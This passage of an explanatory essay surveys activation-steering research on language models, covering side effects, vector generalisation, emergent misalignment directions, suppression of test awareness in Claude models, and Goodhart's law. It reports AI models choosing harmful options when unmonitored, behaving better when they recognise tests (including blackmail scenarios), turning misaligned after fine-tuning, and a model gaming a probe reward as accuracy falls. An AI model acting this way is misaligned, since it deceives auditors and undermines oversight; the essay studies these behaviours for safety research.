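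Suppose the unsteered model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If steering changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09. If steering makes both words equally likely, the divergence is 0.19. Siu and colleagues limit the average divergence on everyday instructions to 0.1, so in this example they would keep the first setting and reject the second.

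Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter therefore prevents many side effects, at least partly by ruling out the strongest interventions. Some large side effects remain, such as the 12.9-point change in social behaviours described earlier, probably because the filter checks only the next token after an everyday instruction. A model could pass that check and still become more flattering a few sentences into its answers.

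### Steering only when the prompt calls for it

Conditional steering, or gating, leaves the model unsteered on most prompts. Siu and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a condition vector, which represents the kind of prompt that needs steering. They apply the steering vector only if the similarity exceeds a threshold learned from examples. They drop the KL filter when steering conditionally.

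For refusal, gating was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of the filtered version. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement. In Gemma-2-2B, one gated method reduced hallucination by 54.5% on questions about contradictory texts.

For bias, gating did worse because the prompts in the bias tests resemble the everyday instructions used to calibrate the gate. Suppose harmful requests have cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 with their condition vector, and everyday instructions have cosines of 0.1 to 0.3. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 separates them. But if bias prompts have cosines of 0.25 to 0.45 with their own condition vector, and everyday instructions have cosines of 0.2 to 0.4, a threshold low enough to catch every bias prompt would also trigger steering on most everyday instructions. Even with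 gating, bias steering sharply reduced accuracy on questions about contradictory texts.

Even a perfect gate doesn't make the steering vector more specific. If the gate opens on one prompt in ten, the average side effect over all prompts is a tenth as large, but each steered answer may change as much as it would without the gate. Gating suits traits that matter only for certain requests. A developer who wants a model to be concise all the time would have to leave the gate open. Preventative steering during fine-tuning, described earlier, avoids steering at run time but requires retraining the model.

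### Steering three attention heads

The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so a vector taken from it may contain a lot that is unrelated to the trait. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that produce the trait and steered only those. They studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless.

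They first computed a difference-of-means vector before and after every component. In each model, the direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed nearly constant. They scored each attention head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution and the whole layer's vector. Three heads in each model scored much higher than the rest.

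To check that these heads matter, the researchers zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-7B while prompting the model to adopt each persona. This made the personas much weaker, whereas zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same.

They then compared steering the three heads with steering at other places, including the residual stream. For each place, they found the strongest trait expression they could get at every level of coherence from 80 out of 100 upward, and averaged the results. Steering the heads gave the highest average in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 60.7 with the heads and 17.8 with the usual method, which adds the vector to the residual stream at the end of a layer.

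The exceptions in Llama-3.1-8B all involved amplifying the evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for steering the heads. Amplifying these personas through the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful answers depend on more of the model than style does.

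This is good evidence that steering fewer components can protect coherence, but it is little evidence about whether steering one trait moves others. The researchers didn't measure whether making the model funnier also made it more sycophantic. The same three heads had the highest scores for all six personas, so steering only those heads doesn't separate one persona from another. The researchers also found such heads in the larger models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they were spread over several layers, which may make the method harder to apply.

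### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

The sparse autoencoder, the separate network introduced earlier, offers a different source of directions. It rebuilds each activation from its dictionary of features:

h ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each f is a fixed direction, and each c is the level of that feature in the current activation. Training adjusts the network to rebuild activations accurately while keeping nearly all the levels at zero. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as apologies or legal language. They steer the model by adding a multiple of one or more feature directions to the activation.

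Steering with an autoencoder's features could, in principle, avoid the confounds that affect a difference of means. The autoencoder learns its features from general text without labels, so a quirk of the researcher's examples can't alter the directions. But the researcher still has to choose which features to use, and the same confounds can affect that choice. If the polite examples are longer than the impolite ones, a feature for long lists will be active more often in the polite set, and the researcher may mistake it for a politeness feature.

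Some of the features chosen for steering look questionable. The method in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features by comparing how often they are active in harmful and harmless answers. The researchers examined ten of the selected features. Four were strongly active on safety-related text, but the other six had no direct link to such wording. Those six might represent something subtler about safety, or something irrelevant that happened to differ between the two sets of answers.

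A feature can also match a concept well and still steer it poorly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave features in Gemma-2 models two scores. Both are based on the words that a feature's direction favours when converted directly into next-token scores. The input score is high if the feature is active when those words appear in the text the model reads, and the output score is high if steering with the feature changes the model's writing in line with those words. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were fairly ineffective even when they seemed relevant. The poor reputation of sparse autoencoders may therefore come partly from choosing the wrong features.

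A feature that steers well may still have many side effects. The directions of 32,768 features can't all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and some features have many close neighbours. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary can change refusal at a much lower strength than an isolated one, but leaves to future work whether crowded features also have more unintended effects. In Duan's tests of GPT-2-small, crowding was the best predictor of which features were disturbed, so the features that are easiest to steer with may be among the less specific.

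Duan cites a 2024 paper by O'Brien and colleagues in which steering with sparse-autoencoder features improved the intended safety behaviour but weakened unrelated abilities. SAE-TS, a method from the same year, was developed to address such side effects. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), it uses a linear approximation to reduce them when steering a single feature.

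A developer can't choose an autoencoder by its technical scores alone. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 autoencoders for the same layer of a model. Neither the number of active features nor the accuracy of the rebuilt activations reliably predicted the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Izawa and colleagues add that autoencoder features often follow single words or their immediate context, and can change when training starts from different random numbers. Both would be drawbacks for steering a trait such as warmth, which runs through a whole answer.

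The case for using sparse autoencoders to avoid side effects is therefore mostly theoretical. Their directions are easier to inspect than a difference of means, so researchers may find an unwanted component before steering. Testing whether they change fewer other traits for the same effect on the target trait requires a comparison that researchers can easily get wrong.

### Side effects at equal change in the steered trait

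Almost any remedy for side effects looks successful if it also weakens the steering. Suppose one method raises conciseness by 40 points and lowers expertise by 10, while another raises conciseness by 20 and lowers expertise by 6. The second has the smaller side effect, but if its effects grow in proportion, raising conciseness by 40 points would lower expertise by 12. The first method would then be the better choice.

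*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) applies this argument to sparse autoencoders. The paper argues that a comparison with ordinary steering is unconvincing if it uses an arbitrary vector or an unmatched default strength, and it matches the two kinds of intervention before comparing them.

Dividing the intended effect by the side effects gives a ratio much like *PERSONA*'s figure of 18% for carelessness relative to nervousness. Such a ratio summarises one setting well, but it may not hold at another strength, because effects don't always grow in proportion.

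SteeringSafety gives an example of how such ratios can mislead. One method of reducing bias in Qwen-2.5-7B had an effectiveness-to-entanglement ratio of 8.37, while projecting out the refusal direction in the same model had a ratio of 4.62. Bias steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, whereas refusal suppression closed more than half, so the bias method may not be as clean as its higher ratio suggests. The ratio doesn't show what would happen to the other traits if the bias method were strong enough to close half the gap.

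The safer procedure is to run each method at several strengths, score the steered trait and the other measured traits in the answers, and plot the other traits against the steered one. The researcher then compares side effects at a level of the steered trait that both methods can reach. The methods have to be matched on the steered trait's score in the answers, rather than on strength or movement along a vector, because the same strength or movement can have very different effects from one method to the next.

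Sometimes no steering vector reaches the trait level at which a developer wants to compare side effects. In Bhandari and colleagues' main results, the vectors for neuroticism moved the trait by at most 0.7 points in Ministral-8B, compared with about 3 points in Llama-3-8B. A developer who needs a change of 2 points in Ministral-8B can't choose among those vectors by their side effects, because none of them moves the trait far enough.

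## Does a control signal keep its meaning in other contexts and models?

A developer chooses a steering vector after testing it on certain prompts in one version of one model. Using the vector elsewhere assumes that its direction still represents the same property. That assumption includes three claims: the signal's level tracks the property (reading), moving the activation along the signal changes the property (pushing), and the signal tracks or changes only that property (exclusivity).

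### Reading, pushing and exclusivity

Suppose an activation has three entries. Answers become more polite as the first entry rises, and longer as the third rises. In ordinary text the second entry always equals the first, but later layers don't use it. A probe on the second entry therefore measures politeness perfectly in ordinary text, but adding to that entry doesn't change the answers. Adding (1, 0, 1) to the activation makes the answers more polite, but also longer. Adding 2 to only the first entry makes the answers more polite without changing the second entry, so the probe no longer measures politeness correctly.

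In real models, too, a direction can detect a trait without reliably steering it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, the Big Five study mentioned earlier, found that directions computed from the last token of the prompt cleanly separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait in Llama-3.3-70B, but steering vectors taken from the same token position did not steer reliably.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a more lopsided result. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models from four families put code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. One direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models strongly suppressed the stray code, but adding it to the original models had little or no effect. Tests with control directions supported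 the signal's specificity in three of the four families. Stray code is an odd measure of harmful behaviour, so the result is better evidence about the difference between detecting a trait with a direction and steering with it than about misbehaviour.

Pushing without exclusivity needs no new illustration, because Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrices are full of it.

### From one prompt to another

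In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a vector that works on average also works on individual prompts. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, covering traits such as narcissism and openness. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the trait. For each prompt, they measured the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. The slope of that line is the prompt's steerability.

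Suppose the logit difference rises from −2 to 4 for one prompt, a slope of 2, and falls from 1 to −0.5 for another, a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.75, so the vector appears to work, even though it moves the logit difference the wrong way for the second prompt. Tan and colleagues found prompts with negative slopes for every behaviour, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts had them.

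Part of the variation came from superficial features. A vector often worked better when the answer showing the trait was labeled A rather than B, or "Yes" rather than "No", and the preferred label differed between datasets. This happened even though the researchers had balanced the labels when computing the vectors, which is the usual remedy for such a confound. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

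Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and tested vectors computed under one kind of prompt on another. Traits that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly easy to steer under the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the Llama model and 0.69 for the Qwen model. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for developers, who usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

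Those older models were choosing between two labels. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested written answers from larger models that harmful fine-tuning had made hostile. They took eight questions and either paraphrased them or appended random tokens, leaving the meaning much the same. Between variants of a question that differed only in the appended tokens, a judge's score for "evil" changed by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The next table shows how well two directions tracked such changes. One is the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers, and the other is a regression fitted to the harmfulness scores of 822 separate prompts.

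| Model and fine-tuning data | Change to the question | Difference of means | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice | Random tokens | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | 0.69 | 0.75 |
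| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.33 |

These are rank correlations between group averages, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. A direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones can evidently fail to do so when the wording changes slightly. The fitted direction did better in all six rows, but researchers can compute it only after scoring many answers from the fine-tuned model.

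### Vectors from a single example

A vector can be made from a single example instead of averages over many. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that adjusts a vector until the model gives a chosen output on one training prompt. The researchers tried it on Poser, a set of fictional scenarios that each offer a harmful and a benign option. The model they steered takes the harmful option only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it.

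Poser tested a vector based on contrasting prompts. Both adding and subtracting the vector made the models choose the harmful option. The vector could therefore change the models' behaviour without representing a scale from benign to harmful.

The best single-example vector came much closer to such a scale. Adding it turned 93.4% of benign choices harmful, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of harmful choices benign. Choices that already matched the direction of steering should have stayed the same, and most did. Subtracting the vector altered 1.1% of the choices that were already benign, though adding it reversed 15.9% of those already harmful.

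These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they describe the best of several vectors, which the researchers chose by its test results. Vectors trained on other examples varied in how well they worked, and they varied widely in the tests on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. One example can be enough to find a signal that works across prompts, but a developer would have to check each vector on other prompts before trusting it.

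### When the prompt describes a personality

A system prompt often gives a chatbot a character, so a personality signal has to work alongside that character. To build its signals, the Big Five study had Llama-3.3-70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. The study then gave the model each character's self-description, recorded the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, and used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

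In the steering test, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Five were extraverted, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted, such as "I don't talk a lot". With no character in the prompt, steering with one version of the extraversion vector moved the choices steadily between the introverted and extraverted ends of the range. When the researchers added a description of an extraverted person, steering had no observable effect at any strength they tried. They could not usefully steer harder, because strengths beyond 0.4 in either direction produced gibberish.

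The comparison may have favoured the description, because the researchers added the vector at the last token of the input, whereas the model can attend to the description throughout its answer. They measured this effect only for extraversion. Steering changed open-ended answers little even without a description, but the researchers judged those answers by inspection and note that personality may not show much in a reply about primary colours.

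### Steering two traits together

Adding a second steering vector also changes the context in which the first one acts. Before combining vectors, Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits by the effect of each vector alone, using trait scores from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at the highest steering strength. Steerable traits started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Intractable traits started below 70 and barely changed, or yielded no usable vector.

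Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one. For gpt-oss-20b the counts were 18, 29 and 5, excluding "evil", for which the model refused to write examples. So whether a vector strengthens its trait depends partly on the model. A natural trait's vector may work even if it barely raises the trait's score, because that score starts near the top. Suppressing the trait would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

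They then steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy, applying both vectors at layer 20 and the maximum strength of 2.5. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. It is dominant if one trait stays at 50 or above while the other loses more than 20 points, and destructive if both lose more than 20. For example, if two traits score 85 and 80 alone, scores of 75 and 70 together are constructive, 75 and 40 are dominant, and 40 and 30 are destructive.

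| Kinds of trait in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

In 107 of the 171 pairs, at least one vector lost much of the effect it had alone. Some classifications near the boundaries are arbitrary. For example, if both traits in a pair fall from 85 to 60, the pair fits the definitions of both "dominant" and "destructive".

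The interference may come from the size of the combined push rather than from the traits. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each at strength 2.5, add up to a push about as long as one vector at strength 3.5, and the sum is longer if they point in similar directions. Pushes of that size can garble the text, which would lower both scores whatever the traits were. However, garbling should also have lowered the scores of pairs with a natural trait, and none of those pairs was destructive. Combining each trait's vector with a random vector of matching length would settle the question, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control.

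### Emergent misalignment: one direction or several?

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a signal extracted beforehand may no longer match it. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusals and describes its cause as still contested.

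If a single direction represents misbehaviour in general, a signal from one fine-tuned model should also work in others. Some evidence supports this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that was the most effective at steering the original model toward misalignment. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal.

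In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on three kinds of bad advice and looked for components the resulting versions shared. For each version, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction, and three heads appeared in all three lists. They then replaced the outputs of the five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

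| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the effect depends on which heads the researchers replaced. But the test used only nine prompts, and the example answers used to derive all three directions came from the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their directions may encode style or content as well as misalignment.

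All three datasets also consist of advice, which may be why the models look so alike. Li, Dai and colleagues compared misalignment directions from models trained on a wider range of data.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
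| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same content written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that rewriting the same bad advice as code changed the direction considerably. Projecting out a direction taken from a different model can also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Projecting out its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but projecting out the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so the second projection left the medical direction nearly intact and must have disturbed something else, though it is hard to say what without a random direction for comparison.

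Nadaf's work on Qwen2.5-14B is the strongest case for a shared structure that includes code. He had the model read the same answer after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the answer's content could not explain the difference in activations. The resulting subspaces for four domains, one of them code, overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Adding the shared structure to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

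This doesn't necessarily contradict the low cosines for insecure code, because a villainous persona may be only part of emergent misalignment. A model may represent reckless speakers similarly in every domain, while fine-tuning on code changes it mainly in other ways. Li, Dai and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts close to their training data, whereas models prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

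### Narrow and broad misbehaviour

Evidence so far suggests that the signal for broad misbehaviour overlaps with the signal for the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. A developer would need separate signals to remove only the broad misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the changes on the narrow training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a steering vector built from one narrow training domain caused misbehaviour in all 16 domains tested.

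Nadaf tried to separate the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment. He projected their shared structure out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. But the score for the narrow behaviour also fell, from 0.90 to zero. He points out that this score came from the same alignment ratings as the broad measure, so anything that made answers look better overall would have lowered it. The experiment shows that the intervention was not selective, but not that one direction carries both behaviours.

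The random control in that experiment is also a milder intervention than it appears. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average about 0.08% of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional activation, and a subspace the model uses probably contains much more. Nadaf acknowledges that he did not match the two on this measure. Timing also mattered, since projecting the same structure out after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment, even though the signal had been necessary for the behaviour to form.

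Some control signals still work after fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one version of the method and 74.6% with another. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the vector could still have worked if it had. After a 60-degree rotation, half of each push would still lie along the new direction.

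The same steering reduced misaligned answers only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, so restoring honesty did not restore everything else.

Results also depend on details that are easy to overlook. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the effect to differences in answer length. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. Moving a signal to a different model adds uncertainty. *Actionable Activation Directions* reports that misalignment directions could be translated between four model families with better than chance accuracy, but the accuracy varied greatly depending on which family was the source and which was the target. Steering with the same aim can also have different side effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers left and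 Llama's right.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Auditors rely on all three claims when they steer a model so it stops recognising tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. If it behaves worse after the steering, the ordinary test results may have been too favourable.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these representations had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. With them suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5.

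Anthropic found that steering Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Claude Opus 4.6*, adds that the steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had much less effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. This weakens the claim about pushing, because an intervention that mostly stops a model from mentioning a test may leave it as aware of the test as before.

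The claim about reading is better supported. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

The claim that a direction represents only the intended trait is the hardest to defend. Test scenarios tend to look more suspicious and be more morally loaded than ordinary requests, so a direction that separates the two may also represent suspicion. Relatedly, Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested. If so, suppressing that thought would make the model more compliant without showing how it behaves in real use, where the same wariness would still help it resist misuse.

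Comparing a test-awareness direction with random directions cannot show that it represents test awareness, because random vectors usually have very little effect, as the earlier checks showed. If suppressing the direction changes behavior more than a random vector does, the direction represents something the model uses, but not necessarily the belief that it is being tested.

Vectors for unrelated concepts, extracted by the same procedure, are a more demanding control than random vectors. Gentic.news describes a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 in which such vectors, including one about where to place things on a shelf, reportedly affected the model's behavior. This account is second-hand and deserves caution. Suppose a model attempts blackmail in 2% of runs, and in 8% after an auditor suppresses test awareness. The rise looks specific to test awareness if random vectors give 2%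 or 3%, but not if vectors for a dozen unrelated concepts give anything from 1% to 9%.

An auditor could also group equally tempting scenarios by whether the unsteered model shows internal signs of recognising a test, then compare how steering affects each group. If awareness of the test was restraining the model, suppressing that awareness should increase misconduct mainly in the scenarios where those signs appear. A similar increase in both groups would suggest that the vector had weakened something else, such as the model's general caution.

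## When is this Goodhart's law, and what if a model is trained on the signal?

A control signal can also lose its meaning because people rely on it too heavily. Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure, but not every side effect of steering is an example. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their paper doesn't discuss activation steering, so applying these mechanisms to it requires interpretation.

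### Selecting for a high reading

Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects for a proxy that measures the goal imperfectly. Suppose a probe's reading is the sum of a trait and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Texts selected for a reading 4 units above the mean then average only 2 units above the mean in the trait, and noise accounts for the other 2. If the noise had three times the variance of the trait, they would average only 1 unit above.

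In steering, the "noise" in a probe's reading may be another trait. If the reading is the sum of politeness and answer length, the selected texts are on average 2 units more polite and 2 units longer. Using this probe to choose answers or training examples can produce a side effect before anyone steers the model's activations.

The same mechanism affects the choice of steering settings. Suppose a developer tries 50 combinations of layer and strength that all work equally well, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best-scoring combination will look about 0.22 points better than it is.

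Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about regressional effects, and that a definition broad enough to include them would cover a great deal. The objection is reasonable, because the relationship between reading and trait hasn't collapsed in the politeness example. A higher reading still goes with more politeness, though less than the reading indicates.

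### Pushing the signal

Extremal Goodhart, the failure outside the normal range, can happen when a researcher's model of an effect is too simple. Suppose steering at strength a raises a trait by a − 0.1a², but a researcher tests only low strengths and concludes that the trait rises by a. At a strength of 0.5, the prediction is 0.5 and the true rise is 0.475. At 5, the prediction is 5 and the true rise is 2.5. At 10, the prediction is 10 and the trait doesn't rise at all.

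The system may also behave differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another higher up. Strong steering resembles both cases, because its dose-response curves bend and the model's output can suddenly collapse into repetition.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. A teacher who alters students' marks raises their scores, but the students haven't learned any more. Steering is also an intervention. The researcher sets part of the activation directly, so a higher reading of that part is not evidence that the trait increased.

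*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project report, tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained to solve arithmetic puzzles. The probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98% of the time. Yet pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy, with a difference of between −7 and +2 percentage points compared with random pushes of the same size. The test used only 97 partial solutions, so it could have missed a small effect, but the probe was clearly much more useful for recognising correct answers than for producing them.

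*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the causal mechanism to a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. If informative answers are usually long, the reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting high-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no better. A steering vector computed from confounded examples has much the same problem.

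Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that responds to the proxy for its own purposes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Ordinary steering has no such second party, because the model's parameters stay fixed while the researcher changes its activations. Training on the signal, however, changes the parameters in whatever way raises the reward.

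Whether that counts as adversarial depends on the definition. A training algorithm has no goals of its own, so its failures could also be extremal or causal ones that a thorough search happened to find. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect adversarial effects in its experiments, because its models were not capable enough to adopt adversarial strategies.

### When more optimisation does harm

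Past some point, further optimisation may be useless or may make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error, keep only the options that score highest on the measure, and calculate the correlation between the measure and the goal among those options. A correlation near zero indicates the weak form, and a negative one indicates the strong form.

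The result depends on how common very large errors are. If both the goal and the errors are normally distributed, large errors are so rare that the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly. If large errors are somewhat more common and the goal has a maximum, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, the correlation can become negative.

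Suppose a trait has a standard deviation of 1 unit across many texts. A probe measures it almost perfectly, except in one text in a thousand, where an odd phrase adds 20 units to the reading. The top 10% of texts by probe reading are about 1.7 units above average in the trait. But the top 0.1% are nearly all texts with the odd phrase, and their trait level is about average, so the stricter selection loses the whole benefit.

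El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how strictly one can select before heavy-tailed errors might make selection counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, the limit is the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits assume that the error is independent of the goal, which may not be true of a probe. Still, they illustrate why a probe's average accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to its accuracy when someone searches for the highest reading.

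### When nothing is optimised

If a developer adds a vector once, at a low fixed strength, and the answers sound less expert, the developer has not searched for anything. The steered trait and sounding expert are connected, either in the vector or in the later layers, so on this view, calling the result Goodhart's law only renames an ordinary correlation.

For most of the side effects in Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrices, this objection is right. Each vector still changed the behaviour it was meant to change, so the relationship between the push and the steered trait had not broken down. The developer also wants the other traits to stay fixed, but a difference of means doesn't account for that goal, so there was no good relationship between the push and that goal to begin with. A single weak push that raised the reading without changing the steered trait would be a clearer case of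 causal Goodhart.

Goodhart's law becomes relevant when someone optimises for the trait score. If a developer tries 30 layers at 10 strengths each and keeps the setting with the highest score, they have picked the best of 300 by a measure that ignores everything else. This favours settings that slightly increase the steered trait while damaging fluency or other traits, as in the emotion-steering results described earlier.

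Training a model on a signal optimises for that signal far harder than steering does, because it adjusts the model itself over hundreds of rounds. Preventative steering is not an example of such training, because it does not reward the model for any reading along the vector.

### Rewarding the reading alone

In reinforcement learning, each answer a model writes receives a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Yeung and Ramaswamy used their probe's estimate of whether an answer was correct as the only reward. The model worked on puzzles in which it had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, so a program could check its answers exactly. The researchers recorded the results of these checks but did not use them for training.

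| Training step | Probe's average reading | Accuracy by exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% |

For the first 20 steps, optimising the reading did no harm. After that, the reading rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell by nearly half, which fits the strong form of Goodhart's law. In a second run, which started from a less accurate model, accuracy fell from 29.8% to 16.6%.

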